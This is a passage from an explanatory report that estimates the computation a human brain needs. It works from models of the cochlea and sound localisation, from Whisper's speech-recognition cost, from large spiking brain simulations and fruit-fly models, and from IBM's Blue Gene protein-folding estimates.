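The ear itself is the part of the hearing pathway with the best-tested models. Richard Lyon of Google developed one called CARFAC ("cascade of asymmetric resonators with fast-acting compression"). Sound passes through a chain of filters, each tuned to a slightly lower frequency than the last, much as a wave travels along the cochlea's membrane. At each point the model amplifies louder sounds less, as outer hair cells do. It also models the inner hair cells, including their store of chemical transmitter, which runs down and recovers over a few milliseconds.

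According to *Autoencoding sensory substitution* (2019), CARFAC reproduces the mechanics of the human cochlea exceptionally well compared with other hearing models. Models that treat the cochlea as a transmission line, with waves travelling in both directions, need even more computing than CARFAC.

Lyon, Schonberger and colleagues (2024), in *The CARFAC v2 Cochlear Model in Matlab, NumPy, and JAX*, timed the second version with 71 frequency channels and 22,050 sound samples a second. On a 2.6 GHz Xeon processor, a second of sound for one ear took about 0.04 seconds. An older version of the model, written in C++, was about twice as fast on a single thread. They didn't report the number of operations, but the C++ timing gives a rough idea:

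0.02 × 2.6 × 10^9 ≈ 5 × 10^7 clock cycles per second of sound

That is about 33 cycles for each channel and sample. At one or two operations per cycle, the model needs 5 × 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s. Even at the processor's maximum of 32 operations per cycle, which a program like this is unlikely to approach, the total would be under 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s.

The same tests show why timings can mislead anyone estimating how much computing a brain needs. On the same machine, the same model took 2.42 seconds to process each second of sound when written with NumPy, a popular Python library, and 0.04 seconds with JAX, a library that compiles the program for the hardware. An estimate of the computing an ear needs could therefore be 60 times higher if it were based on the NumPy version.

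Lyon and colleagues now recommend 48,000 samples a second for modelling human hearing, which would roughly double the computing. The human cochlea has about 3,000 inner hair cells, while the model has 71 channels. Giving each cell its own channel, at the higher sampling rate, would take nearly 10^10 FLOP/s. That would probably be wasteful, since neighbouring hair cells respond to almost the same frequencies and a program could fill in the values between channels.

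The model's output is also simpler than real nerve activity. It is zero in silence and can fall below zero, whereas real nerve fibres fire even in silence and can't have negative rates. Fibres also differ in how often they fire in silence, and Lyon and colleagues planned to add separate outputs for the different kinds.

In a passage that sivy (2007), in *Brain Power*, quotes, the inner ear does the equivalent of at least a billion floating-point operations a second on 14 microwatts. This is between the estimates for the 71-channel model and for one channel per hair cell. It also allows a comparison by energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 1.4 million times as much, and scaling up by that ratio gives

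10^9 × 1.4 × 10^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

This estimate could easily be too high. The cochlea's fluid and membrane do much of the filtering by moving, so the ear may get far more useful work from each joule than brain tissue does.

Engineers still use CARFAC for practical jobs. In *Bio-inspired efficient cyclostationary analysis in machine and underwater acoustic recordings*, Sone, Soti and colleagues (2026) ran a 64-channel version on one thread of a desktop processor to detect the rhythm of a ship's machinery under water. It ran between 2 and 37 times as fast as a standard method. In a recording of a healthy bearing, it found the rotation of the shaft at 30 cycles a second and its multiples at 60 and 90. It did less well on the noisier recording of a ship. These tests show how little computing such a model needs, but they don't compare it with human hearing.

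### Locating sounds with one program or another

The computing needed to locate a sound can be worked out in the same way. A simple method takes the output of both cochleas, shifts one against the other, and finds the shift at which they match best. With 71 channels, 22,050 samples a second and a maximum difference of 0.7 milliseconds, there are 31 shifts to try. If each takes a multiplication and an addition, the comparison needs

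71 × 22,050 × 31 × 2 ≈ 10^8 FLOP/s

Two cochlea models add up to 2 × 10^8, so the total is about 3 × 10^8, less than a hundredth of Watts's estimate. But this program would be worse than a person at telling nearby directions apart, since its shifts are 45 microseconds apart and people can detect differences of about 10 microseconds. Someone who wanted to be sure of matching human precision might use 3,000 channels and 100,000 samples a second, which means 141 shifts:

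3,000 × 100,000 × 141 × 2 ≈ 8 × 10^10 FLOP/s

This is close to Watts's 10^11, although he may have reached his figure in a different way. The two programs use the same method, but one does several hundred times as much arithmetic as the other. Most of the extra arithmetic is probably unnecessary, because a program can find the best shift on a coarse grid and then estimate its position between the grid points.

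Sounds are harder to locate in real rooms, because walls reflect them to the listener from many directions and other sounds overlap. In 2022 Andrew Francl and Josh McDermott of MIT trained neural networks to locate natural sounds in simulated rooms with echoes and background noise. Like people, the networks learned to depend on differences between the ears in timing at low frequencies and in level at high ones. They also gave most weight to the first of two sounds that arrived close together, as people do. Networks trained without echoes or noise behaved less like human listeners. Imitating people closely may therefore depend as much on the sounds a network trains on as on the amount of arithmetic it does.

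### Networks trained on hearing tasks

Watts worked out what each region computes and programmed it directly, whereas more recent models mostly learn their own methods from examples. In 2018 Alexander Kell and colleagues, also in McDermott's group, trained a network on two-second clips of sound to identify the word in the middle of a clip from 587 possibilities and to sort music into 41 genres. The network recognised words in background noise about as well as people did, and its accuracy tended to drop in the same kinds of noise as theirs. Its internal activity also predicted listeners' brain scans better than an earlier standard model of the auditory cortex, even though the researchers hadn't trained it on any brain data.

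The auditory nerve fires in time with the sound wave, with a precision of much less than a millisecond. To find out how much of this detail the brain needs, Saddler and McDermott (2024) trained neural networks on simulated nerve signals with the timing either intact or blurred. Networks trained with precise timing located sounds and perceived speech more like people do, but how much precision they needed depended on the task. A cochlear model that takes less computation could therefore be enough for some kinds of hearing but not others.

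The networks also differ from people in ways that ordinary tests miss. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated artificial sounds that produced nearly the same activity in a network's later layers as a real recording did, so the network treated the two as the same. Human listeners often couldn't recognise the artificial sounds. A network can thus match people's scores on natural sounds while relying on different features of the sound. According to MIT News' *Josh McDermott seeks to replicate the human auditory system*, McDermott still hoped to develop models that perform sophisticated hearing tasks as well as the brain does.

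### The cost of transcribing speech

Speech recognition is much more advanced than locating a sound, and the amount of computing it needs is easy to calculate. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that anyone can download. Its largest version has about 1.55 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. One half, the encoder, processes 30 seconds of sound as 1,500 short pieces, and the other half, the decoder, writes out the words.

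The encoder has about 630 million parameters in its layers, and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every piece:

630 million × 2 × 1,500 ≈ 1.9 × 10^12 FLOP

Comparing the pieces with each other adds about 0.4 × 10^12 FLOP. Dividing the total by 30 seconds gives nearly 8 × 10^10 FLOP per second of sound. The decoder adds roughly 2 × 10^10, assuming it writes about four word fragments a second and considers only one version of the text. Transcribing speech therefore takes about 10^11 FLOP/s, which happens to match Watts's estimate for locating sounds.

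Whisper processes sound much more crudely than the ear does. It measures the energy in each frequency band every 10 milliseconds. Watts had criticised programs that updated this slowly because they blur the individual pulses of a voice. His own cochlea model updated with every sample of sound. Kurzweil credited findings about the early auditory system with "a big leap in performance" in his company's speech recogniser. Whisper shows that a large network with plenty of training can transcribe well without this detail. But it couldn't locate a speaker from the same input, because the timing differences between the ears are far shorter than 10 milliseconds.

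In OpenAI's test on 25 recordings, professional human transcribers had a word error rate only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. But Whisper can make mistakes quite unlike those of people. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and that this happened more often when the recording had long pauses. A person who transcribes a conversation also usually understands it, remembers it, and notices who is angry, and the figure of 10^11 FLOP/s doesn't include the computation for any of that.

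Nor does the figure include training. OpenAI trained the original version on 680,000 hours of audio, which would take 78 years to play. Including the work of adjusting the parameters, training takes about three times as much arithmetic as running, so one pass through the recordings needs about

680,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10^11 × 3 ≈ 7 × 10^20 FLOP

This is as much computing as running the finished program nonstop for more than 200 years, and OpenAI went through the recordings more than once. Building such a system requires this training, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each copy. The running rate is enough to estimate what machine could do the job, but estimating when anybody could build the program also requires the training total. Watts's model needed little or no training of this kind, because people had worked out its methods from decades of experiments.

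### Scaling up from hearing

These figures give very different estimates for the whole brain, depending on the program and the measure of size. The share for speech recognition is a guess.

| Starting point | FLOP/s for the part | Size of the part | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds, simple program | 3 × 10^8 | 0.1% of neurons | 3 × 10^11 |
| Locating sounds, Watts's estimate | 10^11 | 0.1% of neurons | 10^14 |
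| The same | 10^11 | 10 million neurons | 10^15 |
| The same | 10^11 | 500,000 neurons | 2 × 10^16 |
| Inner ear | 10^9 | 14 microwatts of 20 watts | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| Piece of cerebellum | 10^8 | 10^4 of 10^11 neurons | 10^15 |
| The same | 10^8 | 3 × 10^5 of 10^14 synapses | 3 × 10^16 |
| Whisper | 10^11 | 0.1 to 1% of neurons | 10^13 to 10^14 |

The lowest figure is the least believable because the simple program does only a small part of what those neurons do, which makes the estimate too low. The other figures have the same problem to a lesser degree. The 3,000-channel version is probably wasteful, which would make its estimate too high, but there is no reason for the two errors to cancel out.

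Hearing may also be unlike the rest of the brain. Its early stages track tiny differences in time, using unusually fast cells and synapses. A neuron there might therefore do more computing per second than one elsewhere, in which case scaling up would overestimate the brain's needs. But these circuits also do fairly fixed jobs that engineers can describe in a few equations, and nobody has such equations for planning a journey or understanding a joke. Programs for those tasks might need far more computing per neuron, or no more than transcription does. Progress on the ear and brainstem is weak evidence either way, because the functions that researchers understood first were probably among the easiest to program efficiently.

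## What large brain simulations have needed in practice

Watts's programs and Whisper do part of the work of hearing without simulating neurons. Other researchers have simulated neurons, and their largest networks now have as many as a human brain. These simulations test the estimates made by counting neurons and synapses. They have needed far more computing capacity than those estimates, mainly because the processors spent most of their time waiting for data.

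### How a spiking network runs on many processors

Most of the large networks use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a kind of point neuron whose voltage drifts back to a resting level between incoming spikes. A supercomputer has thousands of processors, each with its own memory, so the program has to divide the neurons among them.

A simulation begins by building the connections between neurons. Usually each processor stores the synapses that lead to its own neurons. A processor that holds the sending neurons also needs a record of where to send their spikes, and exchanging lists of connections takes a long time in a large network. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, avoid the exchange by running the same random-number generator from the same starting value on both processors, so that each independently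 selects the same sending neurons. They also build the network directly on the graphics chips (GPUs) that will run it. For a model of a macaque's visual cortex with 4 million neurons, this cut the set-up time from 686 seconds to 56.

The program then repeats three steps for every 0.1 or 1 millisecond of simulated time:

1. Each processor updates the voltages of its neurons and notes which ones have fired.
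2. It sends the identities of those neurons to every processor that has synapses from them.
3. The receiving processors look up the synapses and add their effects to the target neurons.

No processor can get far ahead of the others, because one of its neurons may be about to receive a spike from a neuron on another processor. The simulation therefore runs only as fast as its slowest processor. Real spikes take time to travel along an axon, and including these delays in the simulation helps a little, because the program has that long to deliver each message.

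### The main runs

IBM ran an early mouse-scale simulation, described in Modha (2007), of 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each on a BlueGene/L supercomputer. At an average of one spike per neuron per second, the simulation ran ten times slower than real time.

Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. They used all 82,944 nodes, or individual computers, of the K computer, formerly Japan's flagship machine. Each simulated second took 578 seconds to compute. The cerebellum's regular, mostly short-range wiring makes it easy to divide among processors, and the model had only 79 synapses per neuron. An earlier simulation of about a third of a human cortex on the same machine had more than four times as many synapses in total but only 6 billion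 neurons to update, and it ran faster on fewer nodes.

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) at Fudan University in Shanghai, in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, ran a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as the human brain has, on 14,012 GPUs. They reported 47.8 trillion synapses. However, they gave neurons an average of 100 inputs in the cerebellum and 1,000 elsewhere, which implies about 24 trillion. The published total is twice that, perhaps because each connection acts through two types of receptor. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on the same platform, puts the number of synapses in the real brain at a thousand trillion.

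The most detailed of the large simulations is of a mouse cortex, run on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. According to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), which led the work with the Allen Institute in Seattle, the model has 86 connected regions, 26 billion synapses and about 9 million neurons, each with hundreds of compartments. The simulation used roughly one processor core per neuron and still ran 32 times slower than real time. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower.

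| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse-scale cortex, 2007 (Modha) | 8 million | 50 billion | BlueGene/L, 4,096 processors | 10 |
| Part of a human cortex, 2019 (reported by Yamaura and colleagues) | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 322 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 (Yamaura and colleagues) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
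| Human-scale brain, 2022 (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Detailed mouse cortex, 2025 (GeekWire) | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, nearly the whole machine | 32 |

The Fugaku run gives a measured figure for detailed neurons. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, give its estimated speed as 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If that speed and the factor of 32 describe the same run, each neuron took

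7.31 × 10^15 × 32 ÷ (9 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per simulated second

This is close to the 2 × 10^10 for the artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one neuron. But the model leaves out much of what dendrites do. Neulite's *Publication* describes the neurons as "perisomatic", meaning they have active ion channels only around the cell body. Their dendrites conduct current passively, so they can't produce the sodium and calcium spikes of real ones.

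Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. It may fit in the machine's memory, but it has almost 700 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex, so at the same speed per neuron, one simulated second would take about six hours.

### Why the machines fall so far short of the counts

The K computer's peak speed was 11.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. In the time it needed for one simulated second of the cerebellum, it could have done

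11.3 × 10^15 × 578 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP

Counting spikes gives a much smaller number. At rest, the model's neurons fired about twice a second on average, so with one operation per spike at a synapse the network needs

5.4 × 10^12 synapses × 2 × 1 ≈ 10^13 FLOP per simulated second

The machine's capacity was about 600,000 times this. Stronger input would have made the neurons fire more, but even ten times as many spikes would have closed little of the gap.

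Most of the difference probably comes from updating synapses that have received no spike. In a smaller test on 1,024 nodes, Yamaura and colleagues ran the network with strong input and then at rest. The time spent computing synapses fell only from about 225 seconds to 209, which suggests that the program did nearly the same work however few spikes arrived. If it updated every synapse at every 0.1-millisecond step, it updated each one 10,000 times a second, when twice would have been enough. That would account for a factor of 5,000, the same as for the imaginary animal with 1,000 neurons, and leave a factor of about 120.

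Some of the remaining factor comes from arithmetic, since each update takes several operations and the neurons need updating as well. But the arithmetic units were idle for much of the time. Exchanging spikes took 202 of the 578 seconds. Updating the neurons took another 150 seconds, during which the machine could have done about 2,500 FLOP per neuron at each step, while an integrate-and-fire neuron needs perhaps a few dozen.

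Simulations on newer machines still reach only a small fraction of peak speed. *CerebroSim* describes a simulation on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, that sustained 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The nodes it used have a combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so it ran at about 1% of peak. The mouse cortex simulation reached less than 2% of Fugaku's rated speed, although detailed neuron models require much more arithmetic per spike than simple ones.

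The Fudan timings also show that much of the work does not depend on spikes. When the average firing rate rose from 7 to 30 spikes a second, the time needed to simulate one second rose only from 65 to 119 seconds. A straight line through those two points gives about 49 seconds when no neurons fire.

Multiplying a supercomputer's peak speed by its running time therefore gives a poor estimate of the arithmetic a brain needs. It is a better guide to how large a machine would be needed to run the same program faster, provided the processors could exchange spikes quickly enough.

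### Memory and messages

Early estimates allowed about one byte per synapse, which is enough to store its strength. A program also has to record where the synapse leads and how long a spike takes to get there. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, though a program can shorten this by numbering the neurons on each processor separately. Modha's network had about 20 bytes of memory per synapse. The K computer's program used 0.8 petabytes, almost 150 bytes per synapse, partly because the model had many neurons relative to its number of synapses. At 20 bytes each, the human brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 2 to 20 petabytes, several times more than most estimates made from counts.

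The Fudan team's GPUs had 16 gigabytes each, or 224 terabytes in all. That is less than 5 bytes per synapse, and Golosio and colleagues point out that the platform does not store information for individual synapses. Lu and colleagues said that limited memory and communication bandwidth kept them from giving neurons a realistic number of connections. By their tests, ten times as many synapses would need about nine times as much hardware.

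A simulation can save memory by not storing its synapses. *CerebroSim* includes a method that regenerates a neuron's synapses from a random-number generator whenever the neuron fires, using the same starting value each time so that the targets, strengths and delays stay the same. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works only because the synapses are random and never change. A program would have to store the changes to synapses that learn and the targets of synapses copied from a real brain.

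Reading memory is also slow because a neuron's targets are scattered across the memory of many processors. Each target needs only a small addition, so the chip spends far longer fetching the numbers than adding them. Two parts of the program may also try to change the same neuron at once, and making one wait for the other slows the simulation further. Feng and colleagues avoided this by giving each part its own set of neurons.

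Communication between processors is a problem because it involves so many small messages. In the LineShine simulation, each process (a running copy of the program) sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages of 357 bytes, but the links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. The program therefore combines messages going the same way and passes them on through intermediate nodes. It sends urgent spikes first and uses the biological delays to send others while the processors are still computing. The whole program ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication software, depending on the size of the machine.

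More processors can make a simulation larger without making it faster. When Yamaura and colleagues increased the size of their simulated cerebellum in proportion to the number of nodes, each simulated second took between 425 and 459 seconds to compute on up to 40,000 nodes. With twice as many nodes, it took 578 seconds, and all of the increase came from communication.

### JUPITER and the largest run so far

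In 2025, Golosio and colleagues estimated that JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in a human cortex. The largest network they simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. Their paper doesn't describe a cortex-sized run on JUPITER, although Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reported that the team had "demonstrated" this capacity there.

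For larger sizes, they had four processes on a single node build their shares of a network as if thousands of other processes existed. This is a reasonable way to measure memory and set-up time, but it can't measure how fast the full network would run, because the processes never exchange spikes.

The memory estimate seems sound. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) lists 23,536 GPUs for JUPITER, with 96 gigabytes each. Together they have 2.3 petabytes of memory, or about 23 bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses. On Leonardo, the team fitted 2.5 billion synapses into each 64-gigabyte GPU, or about 25 bytes per synapse. They also tried denser networks. The team does not appear to have published a full run on JUPITER since then.

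In September 2026, Feng and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University reported a larger run on LineShine. The simulation had 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and used 18,432 nodes with 11.2 million processor cores. Holding the network in memory took at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes. The simulation ran almost four times as fast on 18,432 nodes as on 4,608. So computers can now run a network of simple neurons that matches the human brain in number of neurons and, by the low estimates, in number of synapses.

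### How closely these networks resemble brains

None of the human-scale networks copies a particular person's wiring. The Fudan team scanned one of its members and divided the images into about 24,000 small blocks. The volume of grey matter in each block determined how many neurons it received. A second type of scan, which follows bundles of nerve fibres, gave the likelihood of a connection between any two blocks. The program then picked individual connections at random. It could have picked a different set of trillions of connections from the same scans, and the researchers would have had no reason to prefer one set to the other. If memories depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, the network has none of that person's memories.

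The fibre scans don't show which way signals travel. The Fudan model also left out learning and the signal delays between neurons. The LineShine network includes delays, but its synapses are fixed too, because Feng and colleagues judged that biologists don't yet know enough to set the learning rules for a whole brain.

Tests of these networks' behavior have been modest. Lu and colleagues adjusted their model until its simulated blood-flow signals matched scans of the resting brain with an average correlation of 0.93, which shows that the fitting worked. They fitted a version with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and found that larger versions produced very similar signals. Comparing the model with the scans therefore couldn't show whether the other 85.8 billion neurons were behaving correctly.

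The team also tested the model on a task in which the scanned person rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. They worked out what input would reproduce the scans of the person's visual cortex, and fed that to the model in place of the pictures. The simulated activity matched the scans much less closely outside the visual cortex, and the average correlation over the whole brain was 0.53. A separate statistical model, trained on the person's scans and ratings, then used the simulated activity to predict the ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ratings, which is better than chance, but the scans used to work out the input already contained some information about the pictures.

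The simulated cerebellum on the K computer performed part of a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. When it received input like that from a swaying scene, the output cells of the cerebellar cortex changed their firing over a range similar to that in animals. A real cerebellum improves the reflex with practice, but the model could not learn. Learning would also have been hard to test at the simulation's speed, because an animal takes hours or days to learn.

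Feng and colleagues used the LineShine network to simulate a healthy brain and an epileptic one, and described how the firing of 5,638 neurons differed between them. The network's size is an engineering achievement, but nobody has shown that it can see, remember or decide anything. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, expects large networks to do things that small ones can't. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex was more cautious, saying that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

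### The fruit fly

The fruit fly is the opposite case, with a small brain and a real wiring diagram. A laptop can simulate the whole brain using simple spiking neurons. At 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, simulating its 139,000 neurons takes between 0.6 and 6 billion FLOP/s, and storing its 50 million connections at 20 bytes each takes about a gigabyte.

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built such a model from the map of the fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and assumed that the strength of a connection depends on how many synapses it has. They used machine-learning predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to determine whether it excites or inhibits others. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. They also used the model to predict which neurons take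 part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and about nine in ten of the predictions they checked agreed with experiments on living flies.

This is much stronger evidence than a match to brain scans, because the predictions were about particular cells and each could have been wrong. It is also evidence that researchers can learn a good deal from a wiring diagram even without the details of each neuron. But the tests mostly involved short paths from a sense to a movement, where the wiring probably matters more than it would for, say, a change of mood.

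Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) tried to fill in some of the missing details by training a simulated network. They built it from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown properties until it could detect motion. Its activity then agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies. The approach depends on knowing what a circuit is for, which is easier in the visual system than in most of the brain.

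In early 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault was among the demonstration's critics. The brain map behind such models stops at the neck, but the circuits that coordinate a fly's legs are in the nerve cord below, so other software had to turn the brain model's commands into steps. The simulated fly's smooth walking is therefore evidence mainly about that software.

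In May 2026, the Allen Institute still described the existing fly models as basic and reported that scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish to take another three to eight years. A laptop can already run a network of the fly's size, so computing can't be the reason for the wait.

### The missing data

Researchers lack information to put into the models. A wiring map made with an electron microscope shows where the synapses are, but very little about the molecules that determine how strong they are or how each neuron responds. Recordings of activity could supply some of this, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method can yet record single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Different model settings can also produce the same recorded activity, so researchers need to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.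 They rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same animal.

Even mapping the wiring of a whole mammalian brain is still too expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Present methods would cost more than that, because mammalian neurons are larger and people have to correct more of the errors in tracing them.

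Faster computers would still help researchers simulate days of learning, or run a model thousands of times to find settings that fit the data. The Allen Institute thinks that emulating a human brain would need something like a whole data centre and is a few decades away. Even with that much computing, it expects researchers would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the chemicals they release, which nobody can yet do reliably.

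## The first estimates for folding a protein by simulation

People who simulate protein folding already have the kind of data that brain modellers lack. The sequence of amino acids gives every atom and bond in the chain, and the same physical forces act in every protein. In the 1990s the main obstacle seemed to be computing power. In 1999 and 2001, while planning a supercomputer called Blue Gene, IBM made the best-known estimates of how much it would take.

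### Levinthal's count of shapes

Levinthal's paradox is even starker if each amino acid has more than the two positions assumed earlier. Suits, Pitman and colleagues, in *Overview of molecular dynamics techniques and early scientific results* (2005), allow roughly ten, which gives a chain of m amino acids about 10^m possible shapes. If a chain of 100 tried them all at a picosecond each, it would need

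10^100 × 10^-12 seconds = 10^88 seconds

A computer couldn't work through the list either, even if it checked 10^15 shapes a second for the age of the universe, about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the chain tries whole shapes at random and keeps nothing that worked. If each amino acid could settle into its best position separately, the chain would need at most 10 tries for each of 100 amino acids, or 1,000 in all. Real proteins are between these extremes, because their parts affect one another but tend to stay in favourable arrangements once they reach them. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues used a simple model to show that the search takes a realistic time if each wrong position carries a small energy penalty, a few times the energy of random thermal motion. Levinthal had taken the problem in 1968 as a sign that proteins fold along particular pathways.

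Accounts of the plan for Blue Gene show that the simulation would have a trillion time steps, with a billion forces to compute in each. Computerworld's 1999 report said instead that the machine would do more than a trillion calculations for each of the "1 billion ways that a protein can fold", which wrongly implied that a simulation searches through the possible shapes.

### One step of molecular dynamics

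A molecular dynamics program starts with a position and a velocity for every atom. It computes the force on each atom from the positions of the others and divides by the atom's mass to get its acceleration. Then it moves all the atoms forward by a short time, Δt:

new position = position + velocity × Δt + ½ × acceleration × Δt²

It computes the forces again at the new positions and updates the velocities:

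new velocity = velocity + ½ × (old acceleration + new acceleration) × Δt

Then it repeats the process. This scheme, called velocity Verlet, is popular because it is simple and keeps the total energy steady over long runs.

Nearly all the arithmetic goes into calculating the forces. Fitch, Rayshubskiy and colleagues, in *Progress in Scaling Biomolecular Simulations to Petaflop Scale Platforms* (2007), list the work in one step for a system of 43,222 atoms, made up of the protein rhodopsin, a piece of cell membrane and water. About 127,000 forces come from the stretching, bending and twisting of chemical bonds, and about 9.1 million act between pairs of atoms that are not bonded but lie within roughly a nanometre of each other.

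Atoms further apart still attract or repel each other electrically, and these forces fade slowly with distance. *Blue Matter, An Application Framework for Molecular Simulation on Blue Gene* (Fitch, Germain and colleagues, 2003) says that ignoring these forces saves a lot of computing but can make charged molecules behave unrealistically. Instead, the program can spread the atoms' charges over a grid and calculate the long-range forces together, using Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves.

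Simulating the water around the protein takes much of the computing. One of IBM's first test systems was a hairpin-shaped piece of protein with 256 atoms, in a box with 1,660 water molecules, so water accounted for 95% of the atoms. A program can replace the water with a uniform medium that has similar electrical properties, but in some important cases this changes the results significantly.

The time step has to be short because the program treats the acceleration as constant or nearly constant during each step. The fastest motions in a protein are the vibrations of bonded atoms. A bond between carbon and hydrogen stretches and shrinks about once every 11 femtoseconds, so a step of that length would miss the vibration, while a step of about one femtosecond is short enough to follow it. Holding the bonds to hydrogen at a fixed length removes the fastest vibrations and allows steps of two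 femtoseconds.

Programmers can check whether their steps are short enough by watching the total energy, which should stay constant. For short steps, the error in the energy grows with the square of the step's length, so doubling the step should quadruple the error. Suits and colleagues used this test to find mistakes in their program.

Longer simulations also have to be more accurate. Fitch and colleagues give the example of an energy error that heats the system by 0.07 degrees per nanosecond. After 10 nanoseconds that is only 0.7 degrees, but after a microsecond it is 70, enough to destroy many proteins. In their own rhodopsin simulation, the error came to about one degree in 1.6 microseconds.

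Simulating a millisecond of folding takes a trillion one-femtosecond steps. The computer has to run them in order, because each step starts from the atoms' positions at the end of the previous one. A computer with more processors can divide up the work within a step, but it can't compute several steps at once.

### IBM's estimates of 1999 and 2001

In December 1999, IBM announced that it would spend $100 million over five years on a computer capable of 10^15 operations a second, about 500 times as fast as any at the time. According to a company text that Rible passed on in *here 'they' go again* (1999), IBM planned to put 32 simple processors on a chip, 64 chips on a board, eight boards in a rack and 64 racks in a room. The machine would have just over a million processors, each capable of 10^9 operations a second.

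*Blue Gene* (Clark, 1999) reposts a Reuters report in which Paul Horn, the head of IBM Research, said the team would begin with a chain of 50 amino acids. The full machine would later take up to a year on chains of 300 to 600. C2 Wiki's *Blue Gene* lists the main inputs to the estimate for a protein of about 300 amino acids: more than a billion forces over a trillion time steps. A slide credited to IBM in the University of Alberta's *Grand Challenges* gives the folding time as one millisecond, which equals a trillion steps of one femtosecond each.

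These figures leave very little arithmetic for each force. In a year, the machine could do

10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^22 operations

and the number of forces to compute was

10^9 × 10^12 = 10^21

So the plan allowed about 30 operations per force, which is close to the minimum. Finding the squared distance between two atoms takes eight operations, and the program must then calculate the strength of the force and add its three components to the totals for both atoms. The plan left almost no time for fetching data or waiting for other processors.

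In 2001 IBM's scientists described the project in more detail in *Blue Gene* (Allen, Almasi and colleagues). The estimate associated with that plan appears, without a source, in Techglimpse's *IBM’s Blue Gene exploring Protein Folding mystery*. It covers 10^-4 seconds of folding, a tenth of the earlier duration, for a protein and water with 32,000 atoms in all. The number of steps is

10^-4 ÷ 10^-15 = 10^11

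and the total is

10^11 steps × 10^9 interactions × 1,000 instructions = 10^23 instructions

At 10^15 a second, this takes 10^8 seconds, or about three years.

| Input | 1999 announcement | 2001 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 1 millisecond | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Time steps | 10^12 | 10^11 |
| Forces per step | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| Operations per force | about 30, implied | 1,000 |
| Total operations | 3 × 10^22, implied | 10^23 |
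| Time at 10^15 a second | 1 year | 3 years |

The estimated computing for each microsecond of folding had risen about 30-fold, although the two results look similar. Simulating the original millisecond with the 2001 inputs would have taken about 32 years. IBM had either become more cautious about how well the machine would run or found that 30 operations per force was unrealistic.

### How good the inputs were

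Both estimates used far too many forces. The number is almost exactly 32,000 × 32,000, which suggests that IBM counted a force between every atom and every other. The rhodopsin program computed only about 211 pairs per atom and handled the rest with the grid. At that rate, 32,000 atoms need about 6.7 million pair forces per step, some 150 times fewer. At 1,000 instructions per force, the total for 10^11 steps falls from 10^23 instructions to about 7 × 10^20. The Fourier transforms add to this, but by much less than the grid saves. Programmers already knew these methods in 2001, so the higher figure is for a simple method, not the best one available.

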